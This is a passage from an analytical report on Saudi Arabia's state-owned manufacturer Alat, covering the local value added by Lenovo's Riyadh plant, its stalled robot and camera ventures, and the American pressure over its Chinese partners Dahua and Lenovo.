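Alangari rejected the criticism that such plants only assemble imported parts. He said the devices would be of Saudi origin, and that design, assembly and production would all take place at the plant. He said parts such as processors and batteries would come from specialised companies, as they do for computer factories everywhere.

A product's country of origin is usually the country where it last underwent major processing or where enough of its value was added. A laptop can therefore be accurately labeled "Made in Saudi Arabia" even if its most expensive parts come from abroad.

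Suppose, as an invented example, that a laptop is worth $500 when it leaves the plant and contains $450 of imported parts. Only the remaining $50, which covers Saudi wages, electricity, local supplies and profit, counts towards Saudi GDP. Two million laptops a year would add $100 million, about 1% of the GDP contribution promised at Alat's launch. Exporting 70% of them would bring in $700 million, but the parts for those exports would cost $630 million.

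Lenovo's accounts suggest that $50 is not unreasonably low. Lenovo had a gross profit margin of 15.4% in the year to March 2026, so about 85 cents of every dollar of sales went on the direct cost of its products and services. The other 15 cents had to pay for research, marketing and management, most of which happens outside Saudi Arabia. Servers would bring in more money per machine, but AI servers contain so many expensive chips that the Saudi share could be even smaller.

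Computers probably won't be cheaper for Saudi buyers either. Alangari said Lenovo charges the same prices worldwide, and that the cost of importing parts partly offsets the savings on shipping, energy and land.

The Saudi share could grow over time. Packaging, cables and casings are the easiest parts to make locally, and circuit boards could come later, but suppliers will want large, steady orders before they build factories. Production of eight million devices a year would attract more suppliers than two million. The chips that Alat once planned would have added much more value.

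Lenovo trained 100 Saudi engineers and technicians in China for six months, and they now support the Riyadh operation. Lenovo is also setting up a research centre in the city, its only one in the region. At the laptop's launch, Aldawood stressed that the skills and knowledge the two companies develop should stay in the kingdom, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. Trained workers could take their experience to other Saudi companies even if Lenovo later moved production elsewhere.

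### Robots, cooling equipment and lifts

Alat's other main manufacturing ventures are further behind.

| Partner | Planned products | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenovo | Computers, servers, phones | Plant built and first laptop shown; volume production due in late 2026 |
| SoftBank | Industrial robots | Factory due in December 2024; no clear public sign that it opened |
| Carrier | Cooling equipment | No clear public sign of a working plant |
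| TK Elevator, a German lift maker | Lifts | Work on a plant in Dammam began in June 2026 |

The opening date for the SoftBank factory was unrealistic from the start, because it was only ten months after the partnership was unveiled in February 2024. Lenovo, which has decades of experience and dozens of plants, needed about a year and a half to get from the ceremony in Riyadh to its first laptop. SoftBank is mainly an investor, and robots are harder to make than laptops because they combine motors, sensors, precision gears and software. Robots also sell mostly to factories, and Saudi Arabia has few of them, so the venture would have needed export customers early on.

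Lifts and air conditioners are better suited to Saudi manufacturing than laptops. They are heavy and bulky, so making them near the customer saves more on shipping. They contain a lot of steel and sheet metal, which local workshops can supply, and the companies that sell them need local staff to install and repair them. A lift plant might therefore add more value in Saudi Arabia per dollar of sales than a computer plant.

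TK Elevator's plant may get fewer orders than Alat could have expected in 2024, because the PIF has cut back some of its largest construction projects. The plant can still supply lifts for ordinary offices, hospitals and apartment blocks.

### An industrial base or a good investment

Supporters can cite Lenovo as proof that Alat's approach works. The company has built its largest factory outside China in a country with almost no computer industry, and has trained local engineers to help run it. If suppliers follow and production reaches eight million devices, Riyadh could become a manufacturing centre.

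A sceptic would say that Alat made a good investment and that the factory was incidental to it. The $2 billion went to Lenovo's general finances, and Alat's paper gain comes from Lenovo's worldwide business, which was growing quickly without any Saudi production. So the PIF could have made money on Lenovo shares without building anything in Riyadh.

For now the evidence favours the sceptics. In November 2026 Alat's investment was worth roughly $1 billion more than it had paid, but there was not yet evidence that the plant had regular output or local suppliers. This could change quickly once production figures appear. The most useful figures would be the share of parts bought in Saudi Arabia and the number of devices exported, since high figures for either would be hard to achieve with an assembly line that existed only to please an investor.

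How the loan ends in 2028 will also affect Alat's influence over the plant. If Alat converts the bonds, it will own around a tenth of Lenovo and keep its right to nominate a director as long as it holds at least 5% of the shares. If the share price falls below the conversion price and Alat takes its money back, it will lose that right unless it holds 5% by other means. Lenovo would then have less reason to keep a struggling Saudi plant open.

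## Chinese partners and the American demand to choose

Two of Alat's main partners, Lenovo and Dahua, are Chinese. Dahua makes surveillance cameras and had been under American restrictions for more than five years when Alat signed with it. In May 2024 Midha said Alat would leave its Chinese partners if they became a problem for the United States. No public report shows that Alat has ended a Chinese partnership under American pressure.

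### The camera venture

Alat and Dahua announced their joint venture, Alat AIVisio Technology, on 20 February 2024, with a planned investment of $200 million. The venture would build Dahua's first factory outside China, according to Dahua (2024). Alat would own the majority, according to the South China Morning Post's *Saudi Arabia’s US$100 billion investment firm Alat piles into SoftBank and Dahua*. Arab News' *Dahua Technology forms JV with PIF-owned Alat in tech push* (2024) reported that the venture planned to start with security cameras for large projects and expected its first product by the end of 2024. Midha wanted to sell the venture's products abroad as well as in Saudi Arabia.

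Dahua had already sold the kingdom face scanners for NEOM. IPVM, a trade publication that has tested dozens of Dahua products, considers the hardware dependable and cheap, but generally not good enough for demanding Western companies.

Other Saudi companies made similar deals. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker under many of the same American restrictions, agreed to make cameras in the kingdom with the Saudi company alfanar, according to Arab News' *Hikvision, alfanar to locally manufacture security solutions*. The state's local content authority had earlier met several camera makers about producing locally. Alat's venture therefore fitted a wider government effort, and Saudi Arabia would probably keep using Chinese cameras even if Alat dropped Dahua.

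### The American restrictions and Dahua's answer

Most of the history below comes from the *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which decides what communications devices companies may sell in the United States. The 2019 entry comes from *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office.

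| Date | Measure | Effect on Dahua | Ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2018 | Section 889 of the annual defence law | Restricts federal agencies from buying or using its equipment for public safety, government buildings and critical infrastructure | National security |
| 9 October 2019 | Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send it American goods or technology, and officials presume refusal for most items | Part in repression in Xinjiang |
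| 12 March 2021 | FCC Covered List | Classes its equipment, for the uses named in 2018, as a security risk | National security |
| 25 November 2022 | FCC order | Stops FCC approval of new covered equipment | National security |

The bureau found that Dahua and seven other companies had enabled abuses, including "high-technology surveillance", in Xinjiang, a region of western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uighurs and other Muslims. Dahua is also on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024).

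IPVM reported that Dahua responded to the 2019 listing with a "strong protest" and said the decision lacked "any factual basis". That claim is hard to believe, because IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* identifies five large government surveillance projects in the region, worth nearly $1 billion to Dahua. They included police stations and "WiFi sniffers", which pick up signals from nearby phones. The FCC cites a Reuters report from December 2024 that Dahua would leave its Xinjiang projects.

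On the FCC's rules, Dahua argued that a ban would delay approval even of products not on the list, and could impose significant costs on the American economy. Neither point bears on whether the cameras are a risk.

None of these measures forbids a Saudi company to work with Dahua. The Entity List limits what suppliers may send to Dahua, including through re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American component could need a licence to move between two buildings in Riyadh if Dahua were the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. At the launch, Midha promised that Alat would be "fully compliant" with American sanctions. Alat could keep that promise and still work with Dahua, as long as it was careful about American parts.

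### Why American officials wanted a choice

American officials worried that Chinese companies could use Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to get technology they are barred from buying from the United States, according to the Bloomberg report that TIME carried. A Gulf company could resell equipment, let a Chinese partner use its data centre remotely, or employ engineers who work on both American and Chinese technology and carry knowledge between the two.

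The argument is strongest for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Alat planned to make chips while working with Chinese partners, so the worry was reasonable even though Midha said its first chips would not be the most advanced. The argument is much weaker for a camera factory that already gets its most valuable technology from China.

The Saudi argument for working with both sides is mainly practical. Saudi Arabia needs American chips for its data centres and foreign companies willing to build factories there, and Chinese companies have been willing. Lenovo's plant is well ahead of the one planned with Carrier, Alat's American partner. Working with both sides also gives the kingdom some bargaining power over prices and terms.

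American suppliers would be harder for Saudi Arabia to replace than Chinese ones. It could buy cameras or laptops from many countries, but American companies dominate the market for the most advanced AI chips. In autumn 2024 Edward Byrne, the new president of the Saudi university KAUST, signalled that it would cut ties with China if those ties put its access to American chips at risk, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. That suggests Saudi institutions would choose the United States if they had to, though many would rather work with both countries.

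### What G42 gave up

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already made this choice. It worked with Microsoft and OpenAI but had bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company under American export controls. American officials feared that China was using its links with G42 for espionage.

In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Huawei hardware and use American suppliers (Confino 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*). It would also wind down ties with other Chinese partners that might pose security risks. The agreement with the United States kept G42's access to American AI systems and, according to TIME, paved the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion.

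At the time of Xiao's announcement, G42 still owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

G42 is an imperfect precedent for Alat. G42 could replace Huawei's servers with American ones, and Xiao said Chinese companies were not leaders in AI anyway. Alat's Chinese partners were supposed to bring factories, which are much harder to replace. The reward for leaving them was also less clear, since Alat had no American deal on the scale of G42's with Microsoft to protect.

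### What Midha promised

Bloomberg interviewed Midha at the Milken Institute's conference in California, and The Japan Times carried the report on 8 May 2024. Midha said the requests "so far" had been to keep manufacturing and supply chains "completely separate". If "the partnerships with China would become a problem for the US", he added, "we will divest".

Headlines presented this as a promise to divest if the United States asked. Midha's condition was vaguer, because it depended on a partnership becoming a problem. That could happen without a formal request, but Alat could also decide that the problem was not serious enough to act on.

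Midha said the United States had not yet asked Alat to drop any partners. It wanted Alat to keep its Chinese and American work separate, which Alat could do while keeping all its partners. This would probably require separate buildings, staff, computer networks and parts suppliers. Alat's launch statement had described the Dahua venture as a "secure and compliant global business", but Midha did not explain in the interview how Alat would keep the two sides apart.

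Divesting would go much further. As majority owner of the camera venture, Alat could sell its share to Dahua, but that would leave a wholly Chinese-owned factory in Saudi Arabia. It could buy Dahua out, but would then need designs and parts from elsewhere. Closing the venture would separate the two companies most completely, but would leave Alat without a factory.

Midha also said that Alat would announce partnerships with two American technology companies by the end of June 2024, and would invest alongside an American investment firm. He did not name any of them. It is unclear whether the two partnerships were ever announced. Martin, looking back in April 2026, mentions no new American technology partner; Carrier was already a partner. Martin's list of deals is incomplete, so it may omit a smaller agreement.

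### Lenovo and the American review

Twenty days after The Japan Times ran the interview, Alat agreed to lend Lenovo $2 billion. Midha's promise was conditional, so the loan did not break it, but the decision suggests that he did not take the American requests as a warning against new Chinese partners.

Lenovo was a safer choice than Dahua because it sells computers widely in the United States and has large operations there. Its American business also gave American officials a say in the deal. One of the contract's ten conditions was clearance by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Alat could waive five of the conditions and Lenovo could waive one, but under the terms Lenovo announced, neither had the right to waive CFIUS clearance.

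The deal closed on 8 January 2025 with "all regulatory approvals required for completion", according to Lenovo (2025). CFIUS must therefore have cleared it, unless the two companies changed the contract. The committee keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for any safeguards.

American officials had a chance to stop Alat's largest Chinese investment and cleared it, which is evidence that they did not object to every Chinese partnership. But CFIUS looks at what a foreign investor could do to American businesses and the technology and data they hold. Its main concern here was probably what the Saudi state could learn or influence through a large stake in Lenovo and a seat on its board. It did not have to decide whether Alat should have Chinese partners, and its clearance of the Lenovo deal is not evidence of how American officials viewed Dahua as a partner.

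If Lenovo's Riyadh plant makes AI servers, it may need separate American permission for the chips inside them, because CFIUS clearance is not an export licence. Laptops with ordinary processors are much less likely to face export restrictions.

The Lenovo deal also made Midha's promise harder to keep. An American objection would not by itself entitle Alat to early repayment. To get out before 2028, Alat would have to negotiate with Lenovo or, if the bonds' terms allow, sell them to someone else. The factory would remain even then, because Lenovo runs it.

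Since then the two companies have moved closer together, and both Midha and Aldawood have joined Lenovo's board.

### What happened to the Dahua venture

The fate of the camera factory is much less clear. There is no clear public sign that it opened by the end of 2024 or later, and neither company appears to have announced an end to the venture. Martin still listed the surveillance deal among Alat's projects in April 2026, but Alat did not name Dahua when it gave him a general assurance about its partnerships.

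Two sets of documents suggest that the venture was small or inactive by 2025. The first is a list of 129 associated companies that Dahua gave the FCC on 22 September 2025, which appears in the FCC's *National Security Advisory No. 2025-01* (2025). Alat AIVisio is not on the list, though a joint venture in which Dahua held a large minority stake would be expected to be there. The FCC warns that the list may not be complete.

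The list also leaves out Dahua Europe B.V., which signed the deal with Alat according to Security Systems News' *Alat and Dahua partner on products and solutions for Saudi Arabia*. Dahua may simply have renamed or merged the subsidiary, since the list includes a Dahua Technology Netherlands B.V.

The other evidence is financial. If Alat held the majority, Dahua's share of the planned $200 million could have been almost $100 million. Dahua's *2025 Semi-Annual Report* (2025) lists total investments of 94 million yuan (about $13 million) for the first half of 2024 and 3 million yuan (about $0.4 million) for the first half of 2025. Dahua could have paid in the second half of 2024, or contributed technology instead of cash, but these figures seem too small for a company paying for a large new factory.

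The most likely explanation is that the venture stalled before much money went into it. American pressure could have caused that, but so could weak orders, Saudi budget cuts or a change of plan at Dahua. The public evidence would look much the same if Alat had quietly dropped Dahua to please the United States, so it doesn't show whether Midha kept his promise.

### Newer rules and Humain

American rules have since made a Saudi camera factory less attractive. In June 2026 the FCC said it would ban imports of more equipment from a group of Chinese manufacturers, widening its 2022 ban on new models, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). In July it voted to bar devices that contain key hardware from Chinese companies it considers a security risk, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026).

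The second rule took effect on 13 October. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, reported its first use nine days later, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Before the rule, another manufacturer could put parts from a listed company into an otherwise lawful device. Now the rule could shut a camera from Riyadh with Dahua smart components out of the American market, even if Alat owned the whole factory. Alat could still sell it in the Gulf and in other countries without such a rule.

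Saudi commitments to the United States could also affect Alat's choice of partners. The security requirements that came with Humain's American chips in November 2025 apply to Humain, and do not bind Alat just because the PIF owns all of one company and most of the other. But the PIF could tell Alat to drop a partner if it thought that partner endangered Humain's supply of chips. Alat has less reason to yield to American demands now that it has abandoned chipmaking, so any serious pressure would probably come through the PIF.
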